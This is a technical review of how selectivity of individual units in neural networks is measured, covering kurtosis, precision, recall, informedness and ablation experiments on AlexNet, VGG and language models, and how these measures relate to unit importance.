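Without a privileged basis, the kurtosis of an activation vector's coordinates should be 3, the value for a Gaussian. Each feature would then point in a random direction, and the coordinates of a random direction in a space with many dimensions behave like independent draws from a Gaussian. An activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions, so its coordinates also behave like Gaussian draws, because a sum of independent Gaussians is Gaussian.

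The measured kurtosis values were far above 3, but they fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activations. The heavy tails were therefore specific to the original coordinates. A kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the features' own activations could happen to be Gaussian.

A few coordinates can produce a high kurtosis. Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer produced outliers, which they defined as absolute values above 6. In an otherwise Gaussian vector of 1,280 coordinates, one coordinate of 20 standard deviations would raise the kurtosis from 3 to about 74.

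They then looked for the cause of the heavy tails. Removing the small dependence on coordinates in the model's normalization step did not remove them. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, yet the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, because it scales the adjustment to each weight separately. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this with experiments in which a model with 12 million parameters developed outlier coordinates under Adam, but models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent had no privileged basis. High kurtosis in the residual stream therefore appears to be a side effect of the training algorithm, and models can perform as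 well without it, so it is poor evidence that the coordinates correspond to concepts.

### Vocabulary kurtosis

Vocabulary kurtosis applies the same statistic to a neuron's weights. Each neuron in a language model's MLP layers has a vector of output weights, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to convert the final residual stream into a score for every possible next token, gives one number per token in the vocabulary. When its activation is positive, the neuron raises the scores of tokens with positive numbers and lowers the scores of tokens with negative numbers. The neuron's vocabulary kurtosis is the excess kurtosis of all these numbers. It is high if the neuron affects a few tokens strongly and the rest very little.

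Vocabulary kurtosis does not measure tuning, because its calculation uses no text or activations. A neuron that fired on half of all tokens could still have a very high score if it promoted only the names of months, while one that fired only in one rare context could score near zero if it had a small effect on thousands of tokens.

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) proposed vocabulary kurtosis as a sign that a neuron's weights encode a single concept. They tested this on "concept vectors", the output weights of neurons that earlier researchers had identified in the language models Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. Each vector strongly promotes tokens related to one concept, and ablating these neurons impairs the model's ability to produce knowledge about their concepts. The median concept vector had higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90% of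 randomly sampled neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B.

Vocabulary kurtosis differs clearly between concept vectors and random neurons as groups, but it is a weaker guide to individual neurons. A tenth of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B scored above the median concept vector, so if concept vectors are rare, most neurons with such scores will not be concept vectors. The test is also partly circular, because the concept vectors stand out for the coherent tokens in their vocabulary projections, and vocabulary kurtosis is computed from the same projections.

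Training produces the pattern. In OLMo-2-7B, the median vocabulary kurtosis was near zero before training, rose sharply early in training, and ended highest in the middle and final layers. Model size may also matter. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found that neurons that recur across independently trained models become more selective in larger models.

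Better evidence comes from ROTATE, a method that Avrahamy and colleagues built on the statistic. ROTATE starts from a neuron's weight vector and successively searches for nearby directions with higher vocabulary kurtosis. Each direction should isolate one of the concepts that the neuron mixes. A language model described each direction and wrote sentences that did or did not fit the description. For input weights, the sentences that fit activated the neuron significantly more strongly than those that did not for 46% to 71% of the descriptions, depending on the model and layer. The figure was 33% to 49% for descriptions based on sparse autoencoder features and 17% to 25% for random ones. High kurtosis alone is not enough, though. FastICA, an older algorithm that also looks for directions with high kurtosis, did no better than chance when Avrahamy and colleagues applied it to related token embeddings.

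Outliers are a problem here as well. Some tokens occur so rarely in training that their vectors remain badly formed and can have extreme lengths. The search for high kurtosis kept converging on these "glitch tokens" until Avrahamy and colleagues excluded them. They also acknowledge that some neurons have functions that are not aligned with the vocabulary, such as regulating the model's confidence or tracking position in the text. A low vocabulary kurtosis therefore does not show that a neuron is polysemantic or unimportant.

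## How different measures judge the same unit

A unit can look highly selective by one measure and barely selective by another. Gale and colleagues suspected that this explained some of the disagreement over object detectors and grandmother cells, so they applied several measures to the same units in one network.

Researchers ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through a trained AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They examined 233 units in the fifth convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in the first fully connected layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the second (fc7). Leaving out the misclassified photographs probably made the units look more selective, since it removed many of the images that were hard to classify.

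### Treating a unit as a test

Unlike the class selectivity index, most of the other measures treat the unit as a test for one class. One picks a threshold and counts every image that activates the unit more strongly than that as a positive result. Images of the class are targets and all other images are non-targets. Four quantities describe the quality of the test:

recall = targets above the threshold / all targets

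specificity = non-targets below the threshold / all non-targets

precision = targets above the threshold / all images above the threshold

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

In *Evaluation*, Powers (2020) defines informedness as the probability that a prediction is informed rather than a guess. Informedness is 0.8 if 90% of targets and 10% of non-targets exceed the threshold, and 0 if both groups exceed it at the same rate.

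The measures differ mainly in their threshold. For precision, Gale and colleagues put it just below the 60 images that activate the unit most, then took the largest share of those images that belonged to a single class. They adapted this from Zhou and colleagues, whose annotators named a concept for the top 60 images and marked the ones that did not fit it. The concept could be anything, including "blue" or "vertical lines", and around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Gale and colleagues' version uses class labels, so a unit that responds only to stripes gets a low precision.

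Recall at perfect precision is the share of target images that activate the unit more than any non-target image does. A score of 1 means that the activations of the two groups do not overlap. Gale and colleagues call such a unit "localist" and treat it as the equivalent of a grandmother cell.

Maximum informedness is the highest informedness a unit reaches across all classes and thresholds. It came from the doctoral research of Martin, who co-wrote the paper. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) compared four measures on small networks and found that each bunched many units at the top or bottom of its scale. Martin judged maximum informedness the most reliable of the four.

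### Scores in AlexNet

None of the hidden units was localist. In fc7, where 1,487 units scored above 0.9 on the class selectivity index, only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision in any of the three layers was 0.08, for an fc7 unit with an index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97 for monarch butterflies. At least one image of something else therefore activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the butterflies did.

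The measures also ranked units differently. Across units, the index correlated at 0.38 with precision and only 0.14 with maximum informedness, while precision and maximum informedness correlated at 0.15. The fc7 unit with the highest index, 0.94, had at most 11 images from any one class among the 100 images that activated it most.

A high selectivity index often did not single out one class. The average index in fc7 was 0.848, and it was still 0.831 when Gale and colleagues recomputed it for each unit's second-best class. Describing one fc7 unit as selective for maypoles would be close to arbitrary, because it scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, and the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly was the orangutan.

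The class selectivity index can also understate a unit's selectivity. Gale and colleagues constructed an artificial unit that responds strongly to every class but slightly more strongly to every image of one class. Its index is 0.06, although its precision and its recall at perfect precision are both 1.

### The monarch butterfly unit

Unit 1199 in fc6, the butterfly neuron from the section on the index, is the clearest example of the disagreement. Its index is 0.92. Its precision is 0.98, because 59 of the 60 images that activate it most are monarch butterflies. It therefore counts as a butterfly detector under the 75% criterion of Zhou and colleagues.

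However, 1,182 of the dataset's 1,241 monarch butterfly images lie below that threshold, so recall there is only 0.05. The butterfly images span the unit's whole range of activation, which has a maximum of 95, and their average is about 39. The 72 butterfly images with zero activation are not obviously worse than the others, since the examples that Gale and colleagues print are easy to recognise as monarchs.

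The unit's maximum informedness is 0.82, and most of this comes from whether the unit activates at all. Its activation is zero for about 597,000 of the images, so a threshold just above zero would already have a recall of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.83, which gives an informedness of 0.77. But about 125,000 images would exceed that threshold, and fewer than 1% of them would be monarchs. So a weak activation is poor evidence of what an image shows, although a very strong one almost guarantees a butterfly.

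### Rare targets

Gale and colleagues found that the unit with the highest maximum informedness, 0.91, also prefers monarchs. They report that over 99% of the images that activate it above its best threshold are not of monarchs, and that the corresponding figure was at least 96% for every unit they examined. They conclude that even the most selective units are poor object detectors.

Much of this result arises because only one image in 581 is a monarch. A unit with 90% recall and 90% specificity would respond to 1,117 of the 1,241 monarchs and 72,030 of the 720,295 other images, so 98.5% of the images above its threshold would be non-targets. If half the images were monarchs, the same unit with the same threshold would have only 10% non-targets above it. For monarchs to make up even half of the images above the threshold in the real dataset, the unit would need a specificity of about 99.8%.

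The paper's terminology makes the result look worse than it is. The paper defines the "false alarm rate" in the usual way, as the share of non-targets that lie above the threshold, but the figures it reports are the share of images above the threshold that are non-targets. If 99% of non-targets really exceeded the threshold, informedness could be at most 0.01.

The figure of 99% is also slightly too high. With an informedness of 0.91, at most 9% of non-targets can exceed the threshold, and even then they would make up only about 98% of the positives. Nearly all the images above the threshold still show something other than a monarch, but it is misleading to take this as a sign of weak tuning, because a monarch is at least ten times as likely as any other image to exceed the threshold.

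Informedness has the opposite problem with rare classes, since it hardly changes when a label is wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures of how well a description fits a unit. One check removes a random half of the concept's labels, which should lower the score because the description has become too narrow. For the unit with 90% recall and 90% specificity, this would cut precision from 1.5% to 0.8% but informedness only from 0.800 to 0.799, because the relabelled butterflies are too few to noticeably affect specificity among more than 700,000 non-targets.

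Another check makes the concept too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a unit that responds to dogs and cats but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The correct label is "pet", but in Gale and colleagues' terms, "animal" gets perfect precision and "dog" gets perfect recall. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two names because they treat the label as predicting the activation.) Only five measures passed both checks, including the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, and intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the unit's activity and the concept by everything that either covers. Passing is only a minimum requirement, but precision and recall each fail when used alone.

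### Naming a unit's preferred images

Gale and colleagues also tested the popular method of interpreting units by synthesizing images that activate them strongly. They used a generator network to produce 100 such images for each unit and arranged them in a grid. Five or six volunteers looked at each grid and reported what object, animal or place, if any, the images had in common. The test covered conv5, half of fc6 and, for comparison, the output layer.

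| | conv5 | fc6 | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units for which at least 80% of volunteers answered "yes" | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Of those units, volunteers' name matched the class of the most active photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Of those units, volunteers' name matched the class with the highest index | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

In the output layer, volunteers usually named the correct class when they recognised something, so the method can work. In the hidden layers they rarely recognised an object, and when they did, the name they gave usually disagreed with the unit's statistics. All the volunteers who saw the grid for one conv5 unit reported an object, which they named "dogs". The photograph that activated this unit most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest index was "monitor".

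These results are too narrow to show that hidden units are uninterpretable. Volunteers had to answer "no" if the images shared only a color, shape or texture, so a unit that reliably detected stripes would have failed. The matching figures for conv5 are also based on only about 11 units.

### Whether the standard is too strict

A hidden unit does not have to recognise butterflies on its own, because the next layer combines its activation with thousands of others. The best evidence that Gale and colleagues' standard is too strict comes from their earlier paper. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) also applied recall at perfect precision to AlexNet's output units. Each of these units is trained to identify one class, yet before the softmax they averaged only about 5%. The goldfinch unit, one of the best,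 scored 8.4%, about the same as the best hidden unit.

The dataset contains only correctly classified images, so every goldfinch in it activates the goldfinch unit more than any other output unit. The network classifies an image by comparing its output units, so goldfinches don't need to exceed a fixed threshold on the goldfinch unit. The softmax makes this comparison, and the same unit scores 95.2% when measured after it. Because the measure gives such a low score to a working output unit before the softmax, a low score cannot show that a hidden unit is a poor detector. In the 2019 paper, Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can underestimate selectivity when a few images from other classes activate a unit strongly.

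Low recall can also be a sign of specialisation. Zhou and colleagues found six units that each responded to a particular type of lamp. Any one of them would miss most lamps, even if the six together missed few.

Other researchers use "detector" for units that score lower than the butterfly unit. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) call a unit in a scene classifier an airplane detector because a threshold on its activation separates airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so this corresponds to an informedness of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for the butterfly unit.

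Gale and colleagues concede that what counts as an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology, but they argue that the term suggests something better than 8% recall at perfect precision. Their examination of supposed bus detectors supports this view. An earlier study had called units bus detectors if the intersection over union between their active regions and buses in labelled scenes exceeded 4%. In one network, the unit with the greatest overlap had no buses among the 100 ImageNet photographs that activated it most. In another, the top unit responded to 99% of bus photographs but also to 49% of the others. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, so a bus in the background of a street scene would count as a non-target. This may explain some of the errors, but probably not all of them.

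Martin adds that researchers have changed their cut-offs from one paper to the next, which makes counts of detectors hard to compare. Reporting the scores themselves avoids this problem. For example, it is more informative to report that 59 of the butterfly unit's top 60 images are monarchs, but that these are 5% of all monarchs, than to say whether the unit is a detector.

### Four measures of face selectivity

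The disagreement extends beyond AlexNet and the measures that Gale and colleagues chose. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four ways of finding face-selective units in a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. Two used cut-offs, 0.3 for the face selectivity index and 0.65 for d-prime. The other two used significance tests, either a rank-sum test of faces against everything else or separate t-tests in which the response to faces had to exceed the response to every other category.

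The share of face-selective units depended on both the measure and the definition of a unit. When Lado and Dobs treated every position in a feature map as a separate unit, up to 20% were selective by the face selectivity index and at most 3% by each of the other three measures. When they summarised each feature map by one number, d-prime gave the highest share, up to 35%. Averaging over a map yielded fewer selective maps than taking its maximum. Only the face selectivity index showed a clear rise in selectivity with depth, so a researcher using another measure might have missed it.

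Cut-offs explain part of this, since a lower d-prime threshold would classify more units as selective, but they do not explain why the measures ranked units differently. Lado and Dobs compared the rankings in a network before and after training. Agreement between the measures increased with depth only in the trained network, where it was higher than in the untrained one from the seventh convolutional layer onward. A score from a single measure is therefore least trustworthy in early layers and untrained networks.

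Researchers disagree about whether untrained networks contain face-selective units. Some have reported them, but Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, tested 35 models and found robust category-selective units in every trained network and in no untrained one. Significance tests for selectivity need care. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) re-examined a test that had identified units selective for the number of objects in an image. The test also found many such units in a network with random weights, but it found none with larger samples.

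Lado and Dobs also trained classifiers to identify 100 people from the activations of 96 feature maps chosen using each measure. Accuracy was very similar for all four measures. They do not report the accuracy for 96 maps chosen at random, which might have been similar too, so the result may not mean that every measure finds useful maps.

### Choosing a measure

The table matches each measure to the question it suits, with the results for the butterfly unit where they are available.

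| Question | Measure | Butterfly unit |
|---|---|---|
| Is the average response to one class much stronger than to the rest? | Class selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Do the strongest activations come from one class? | Precision over the top 60 images | 0.98 |
| How much of the class activates the unit more than anything else does? | Recall at perfect precision | At most 0.05 |
| How well does the best threshold separate the class from the rest? | Maximum informedness | 0.82 |
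| If an image exceeds that threshold, how likely is it to show the class? | Precision at that threshold | About 0.01 |
| How far apart are two categories, relative to the spread of responses? | D-prime | Not reported |
| How often is the unit active, whatever the class? | Fraction of images that activate it | 0.17 |
| Do the unit's active regions coincide with an object in the image? | Intersection over union | Not applicable, because fc6 has no grid |

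## Removing one selective unit at a time

All the measures so far come from recorded activations. To test whether a network depends on its selective units, researchers delete units one at a time and see whether losing a selective unit does more damage than losing an unselective one.

### The procedure

The experimenter runs a trained network on a test set and records its loss, which is low when the network gives high probabilities to the correct classes. They then fix one unit's activation (in a convolutional network, a whole feature map) at the same value for every image, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and run the test set again. The rise in loss is the unit's importance. They restore the unit and repeat the test on the next one.

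Each unit has a selectivity score and an importance, and researchers usually compare the two with Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if the units have the same order on both measures, −1 if the orders are reversed, and close to 0 if the measures are unrelated. It uses only the order, so a few units with extreme effects cannot dominate it. But it also treats tiny differences like large ones, and most units in these experiments had little effect on accuracy, as Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*.

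### The replacement value

The experimenter has to choose a value to fix the unit at. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) compares the first four methods in the table, and Li and Janson (2024) proposed the last in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. The right-hand column shows each method applied to the cat unit from the first section, whose twelve activations include seven zeros.

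| Method | Replacement value | Cat unit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The unit's average activation | 1.125 |
| Peak ablation | The unit's most common activation | 0 |
| Resample ablation | The unit's activation for another input, drawn at random | Usually 0, sometimes as high as 5.0 |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the lowest loss | Depends on the rest of the network |

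Fixing a unit at a constant is equivalent to removing it and adjusting the biases (the added constants) of the next layer, as Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) note in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. Zero ablation leaves those biases unchanged. Mean ablation adds the unit's average contribution to them, so the next layer loses only the variation around that average. Mean ablation should therefore do less damage.

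*On the importance of single directions for generalization*, by Morcos, Barrett, Rabinowitz and Botvinick of DeepMind, reports the opposite. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, mean ablation of feature maps was significantly more damaging than zero ablation, so the paper uses zero ablation in all its other experiments.

The cat unit suggests a reason. Zero ablation leaves its activation unchanged for seven of the twelve images, while mean ablation changes it for all twelve. The changes add up to 13.5 with zero and 16.0 with the mean, but zero ablation makes the largest individual changes, so its sum of squared changes is higher (48.3 versus 33.1). Which method does more harm depends on whether the network is more sensitive to many small errors or to a few large ones. Morcos and colleagues also deleted many feature maps at once in this comparison, so mean ablation would have made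 every image appear to contain faint traces of many patterns, a combination that the later layers had probably never received in training.

Li and Janson call this kind of damage "spoofing", because the replacement value inserts false information about the input. They distinguish it from "deletion", which is the removal of the information the unit carried. Only deletion reflects the unit's importance, but the measured rise in loss includes both.

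Setting a removed unit to zero is not always better than setting it to its mean activation, even in ReLU networks. Amjad and colleagues found zero preferable in small networks trained with dropout, which sets random units to zero during training and so prepares the network for this kind of removal. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights instead, the mean was sometimes better.

Researchers who prune networks to make them smaller often replace a removed unit's activation with its mean rather than with zero. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) expected the mean to change the loss less than zero would. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) adds the means of the removed neurons to the next layer's bias, which adds no computation when the network runs. The mean would be the best constant if the harm grew with the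 square of the change in activation, at the same rate for every input. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) derives a similar result for networks in which small changes to the unit's activation barely affect the loss on any example, but removing a unit is often not a small change.

In language models, the argument for setting a unit to zero is weaker because zero doesn't necessarily mean that a feature is absent. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value, but uses zero ablation in its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation as a check. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as the more aggressive method, since every part of a transformer writes to the same residual stream and removing one contribution can give later layers inputs unlike any in training.

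The choice between zero and mean ablation matters little if a unit's mean activation is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 between the damage from the two methods in five language models with near-zero mean activations. In GPT-2, where the means are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

Li and Janson measured how much of the damage from ablation comes from the replacement value. They ablated attention heads and MLP blocks, which are much larger than single neurons, in a small version of GPT-2 that had to complete sentences with the right name. For the median component, replacing the output with the constant that gave the lowest loss raised the loss by only 11% as much as using zero, 18% as much as using a resampled value and 33% as much as using the mean. So most of the apparent importance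 under the older methods was spoofing, meaning that the replacement value itself disrupted later computation. No method has become standard, but the mean is usually a safer default than zero in a language model. Zero remains reasonable for a ReLU unit that usually outputs zero.

### Selectivity and importance in three networks

Morcos and colleagues applied the procedure to three image classifiers. One was a perceptron (a network without convolutions) with two hidden layers, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The others were the 11-layer CIFAR-10 network and the 50-layer ImageNet ResNet from the section on the index. Morcos and colleagues measured each unit's importance by the loss on test images.

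In the MNIST network, the rank correlation between class selectivity and importance was 0.095, and many highly selective units had minimal impact when deleted. In the CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to be less important. In the ImageNet network, deleting selective feature maps did no more damage than deleting unselective ones.

Pooling units from different layers can by itself produce a negative correlation between selectivity and importance. In all three networks, deletions in early layers did more damage than deletions in late ones, while selectivity rises with depth. The pooled correlation could therefore be negative even if the more selective units were more important within every layer. Amjad and colleagues argue that this reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, explains why their results conflict with the 2018 paper. They trained small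 fully connected networks on three sets of images and deleted neurons in order of selectivity, which they measured with an information-theoretic counterpart of the index. Within single layers of the ReLU networks, deleting the most selective neurons generally did more damage than deleting neurons at random.

This does not fully explain the CIFAR-10 result. Morcos and colleagues computed the correlation separately for each layer. The early layers produced most of the negative relationship, and the later layers showed none. Amjad and colleagues' positive result also depends partly on dead neurons, which have no selectivity and no importance. In one layer of 250 neurons, only about 70 seemed to be active. Deleting those destroyed the network's ability to classify, while deleting all the others had almost no effect. A measure that only separated active neurons from dead ones would have predicted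 importance well in that layer.

Morcos and colleagues repeated the tests with mutual information, which they used as a check on the class selectivity index. Mutual information seemed to have some relationship to unit importance in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network, but otherwise it was also a poor predictor.

Morcos and colleagues also compared selectivity with the L1 norm of a feature map's filter, which is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Earlier pruning research had found that this sum predicts how much damage removing a feature map will do. They reasoned that if selectivity were also a good predictor, the two should be correlated. They found no correlation in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network. This is weaker evidence than the deletion experiments, because two good predictors can be uncorrelated with each other, even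 if each has a correlation of 0.7 with importance.

The L1 norm suggests that selectivity predicts so little because the index does not reflect how strongly a unit responds overall. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the magnitude of a feature map may decide its importance. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) supports this with results from four ImageNet networks, where the groups of units whose deletion did the most damage were both highly selective and highly active.

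### Cat neurons and edge detectors

In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary of the results for a general audience, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" are no more important than "confusing neurons", which respond to a seemingly random assortment of images. The experiments support this if a "cat neuron" is a unit with a high class selectivity index and its importance is the rise in average loss when that unit alone is set to zero. By these definitions, a researcher who studied only the most selective units would have no reason to think those units were the most important.

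The finding means only that selective units are not especially important, and they may still be useful. A unit may matter a great deal for one class but hardly affect average accuracy across classes, or removing it may have little effect because another unit carries the same information. The unselective units may have included edge detectors, so they were not necessarily confusing.

Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes and acknowledge that their results may not apply to selectivity for simpler features. There is some evidence that they don't. According to Amjad and colleagues, Jumpei Ukita found that deleting filters selective for the orientation of lines did more damage in early layers than deleting unselective filters. Morcos and colleagues found that class-selective units mattered least in early layers, so the importance of selective units can depend on what they are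 selective for.

Morcos and colleagues go further and suggest that highly class-selective units may harm a network. A negative correlation does not show this. Deleting a harmful unit should lower the loss, but the correlation would be negative even if every deletion raised the loss, as long as deleting selective units raised it least.

### Deletions that improve classification

Kanda and colleagues found such units. They deleted neurons one at a time from AlexNet's two hidden fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, and did the same in VGG-19, a deeper convolutional network. They deleted each neuron by setting its incoming weights and bias to zero, which is equivalent to zero ablation. They measured the loss on 5,000 images, using the five from each ImageNet class's 50 validation images that the networks classified best.

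| Layer | Median change in loss | Correlation with class selectivity | Correlation with lifetime sparseness (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet fc6 | +0.053% | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| AlexNet fc7 | +0.064% | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| VGG-19 fc6 | +0.023% | −0.32 | −0.41 |
| VGG-19 fc7 | +0.030% | −0.10 | −0.13 |

Deleting a neuron typically raised the loss slightly, and the rise tended to be smaller for more selective neurons. Each correlation covers a single layer, so differences between layers cannot explain it. Most of the convolutional layers also showed a negative correlation. Kanda and colleagues note that the later layers in the 2018 paper showed no relationship, and suggest that differences in architecture or training may explain the contrast.

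Some deletions lowered the loss. Removing an AlexNet fc6 neuron with a selectivity index of 0.96 reduced it by 0.051%, while removing one with an index of 0.71 increased it by 0.293%. Kanda and colleagues call the second neuron non-selective, but it had the same index as the cat unit, and its average response to the class that activated it most was about six times its average response to the others. They concede that "relatively non-selective" might be a better term.

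Kanda and colleagues' results are narrower than their title, which implies that deleting selective units generally improves classification. In AlexNet's fc6, deletion lowered the loss for 597 of the neurons with above-median selectivity, or about 29% of them. The improvements were very small and came from images that the networks already classified unusually well. Kanda and colleagues do not report whether deleting the same neurons helps on other images. Even so, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that removing some of VGG-19's filters raised its accuracy.

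Kanda and colleagues considered whether selective neurons might be useless or harmful for every class, or whether each might help with its own class and interfere with the rest. The results favoured the second explanation, since deleting one of the 597 neurons typically raised the loss for its preferred class and lowered it for the others.

Zero ablation probably contributes to the negative correlations. Setting a neuron to zero changes nothing for images that don't activate it, so ablating a neuron that is active for 1% of images can affect the loss on only that 1%, while ablating a broadly active neuron can affect the loss on nearly all images. Sparse neurons therefore tend to look unimportant when the loss is averaged over all images, even if they are essential for the few that activate them.

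Kanda and colleagues also deleted many neurons at once and varied the mix of more and less selective neurons that remained. Accuracy was highest when both kinds remained, and lower when all the remaining neurons came from either the more selective half or the less selective half. Selective neurons therefore contributed to accuracy as a group, although deleting almost any one of them had little effect.

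### Networks that memorize

The 2018 paper started from the different question of why some networks classify new images well while others only memorize their training set. Morcos and colleagues forced networks to memorize by shuffling the labels of some or all of the training images, then deleted more and more units in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images. In all three kinds of network, accuracy fell faster after training with shuffled labels than after training with the true ones. The memorizing MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were also more sensitive to random noise added to every unit, so the difference was not limited to deleting individual units.

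Their explanation is that a network has to store more information to memorize arbitrary labels than to learn what cats have in common. A memorizing network therefore uses more of its capacity, and a random deletion is more likely to remove something it needs.

Networks trained on correct labels showed the same pattern. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, and the five that did best on new images withstood deletions better than the five that did worst. In another set of 192 networks with various training settings, robustness to deletion had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. The most robust of 48 settings was among the five most accurate 83% of the time. The settings may explain part of this, since a learning rate that leads to poor generalization could also make a network less robust to deletion.

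These experiments show that good networks depend less on individual units. Because the experiments deleted units regardless of their tuning, they don't show whether good networks also depend less on selective units. Morcos and colleagues connected reliance on individual units to selectivity through batch normalization.

### Batch normalization

When Morcos and colleagues deleted feature maps from CIFAR-10 networks, the networks with batch normalization lost accuracy much more slowly than those without it. They also had lower class selectivity, as described in the section on the index. Without batch normalization, a large share of the feature maps were highly selective, and others were dead. Since batch normalization usually improves accuracy on new images, Morcos and colleagues suggested that it may do so partly by discouraging reliance on single units.

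*Network Dissection* (2017) had already reported a related effect of batch normalization. It counts the units whose active regions match labelled concepts such as objects, parts and textures. Adding batch normalization to an AlexNet trained on scenes significantly reduced the number of such units, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. According to the paper, batch normalization makes it easy for training to rotate a layer's axes, which spreads each concept over several units. In the network without batch normalization, the units of the last convolutional layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts after the layer was randomly rotated, although it still contained the same information.

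The effect may depend on the network and the measure. In Amjad and colleagues' fully connected networks, neurons trained with batch normalization and dropout scored higher on the selectivity measure than neurons trained with other methods, partly because more of them were active at all.

Lower selectivity also may not be what makes these networks more accurate, because batch normalization changes many other things, including the speed and stability of training. In *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025) studied sparsity, a closely related property, which they measured as the share of activations that are exactly zero. Their CIFAR-10 networks reached 86% accuracy on new images with batch normalization and 79% without it, but they concluded that its effect on sparsity was not a significant factor in generalization. To isolate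 the effect of selectivity, researchers have to change it directly during training, as *Selectivity considered harmful* did.

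## Damage to single classes and to groups of units

The comparisons in the previous section mostly deleted one unit at a time and measured damage by average loss or accuracy over all classes. Both choices can hide a network's dependence on a unit.

### Accuracy on single classes

In their 2018 ablation paper, Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Unit 115 in the fifth convolutional layer (conv5) responds most strongly to beds. Setting it to zero lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

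The test set contains 200 photographs of each class, so overall accuracy is the plain average of 365 class accuracies. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers that average by 23/365, or 0.06 points, and the loss on bedrooms lowers it by another 0.04. These two classes therefore account for roughly half of the overall drop. Even if a network's accuracy on one class fell from 100% to zero, its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points.

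Many other units behave like the bed unit. Deleting a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by about 50 points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. For more than half of the units in conv5, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, although deleting a single unit always lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

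Looking only at the worst-hit class exaggerates the damage, since at least one of 365 classes will do badly by chance. If deleting a unit changed whether the network was right on a random 4% of photographs, half for the better and half for the worse, the worst-hit class would still typically lose about 4 percentage points of accuracy. Losses of 10 to 50 points are much larger than that, and in the examples that Zhou and colleagues show, the worst-hit classes match what the unit responds to. The few classes that improved slightly after each deletion had no obvious connection to the unit.

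### Selectivity and damage to a class

Removing more selective units tended to do less damage to overall accuracy but more damage to the worst-hit class. The first relationship agrees with DeepMind's 2018 result, which left out the second. Zhou and colleagues plot a loss of accuracy as a negative number, so the first relationship is a positive correlation in their paper and the second a negative one. Of the attributes they tested, only the L1 norm of a unit's weights had higher values associated with more damage on both measures. These correlations pool all of AlexNet's units, so differences between layers may partly explain them.

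A unit's class selectivity also helps predict which class is damaged most when the unit is deleted. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different starting weights and fitted a simple classifier to the conv5 units of three of them. The classifier predicted the most damaged class from the unit's selectivity score for each class. On the other two copies it was right for 38.1% of units, far better than a random guess among 365 classes. A classifier that instead used the overlap between the unit's active regions and labelled objects or textures was right for 38.7%. The difference is about 3 of the 512 test units, so neither measure is clearly better.

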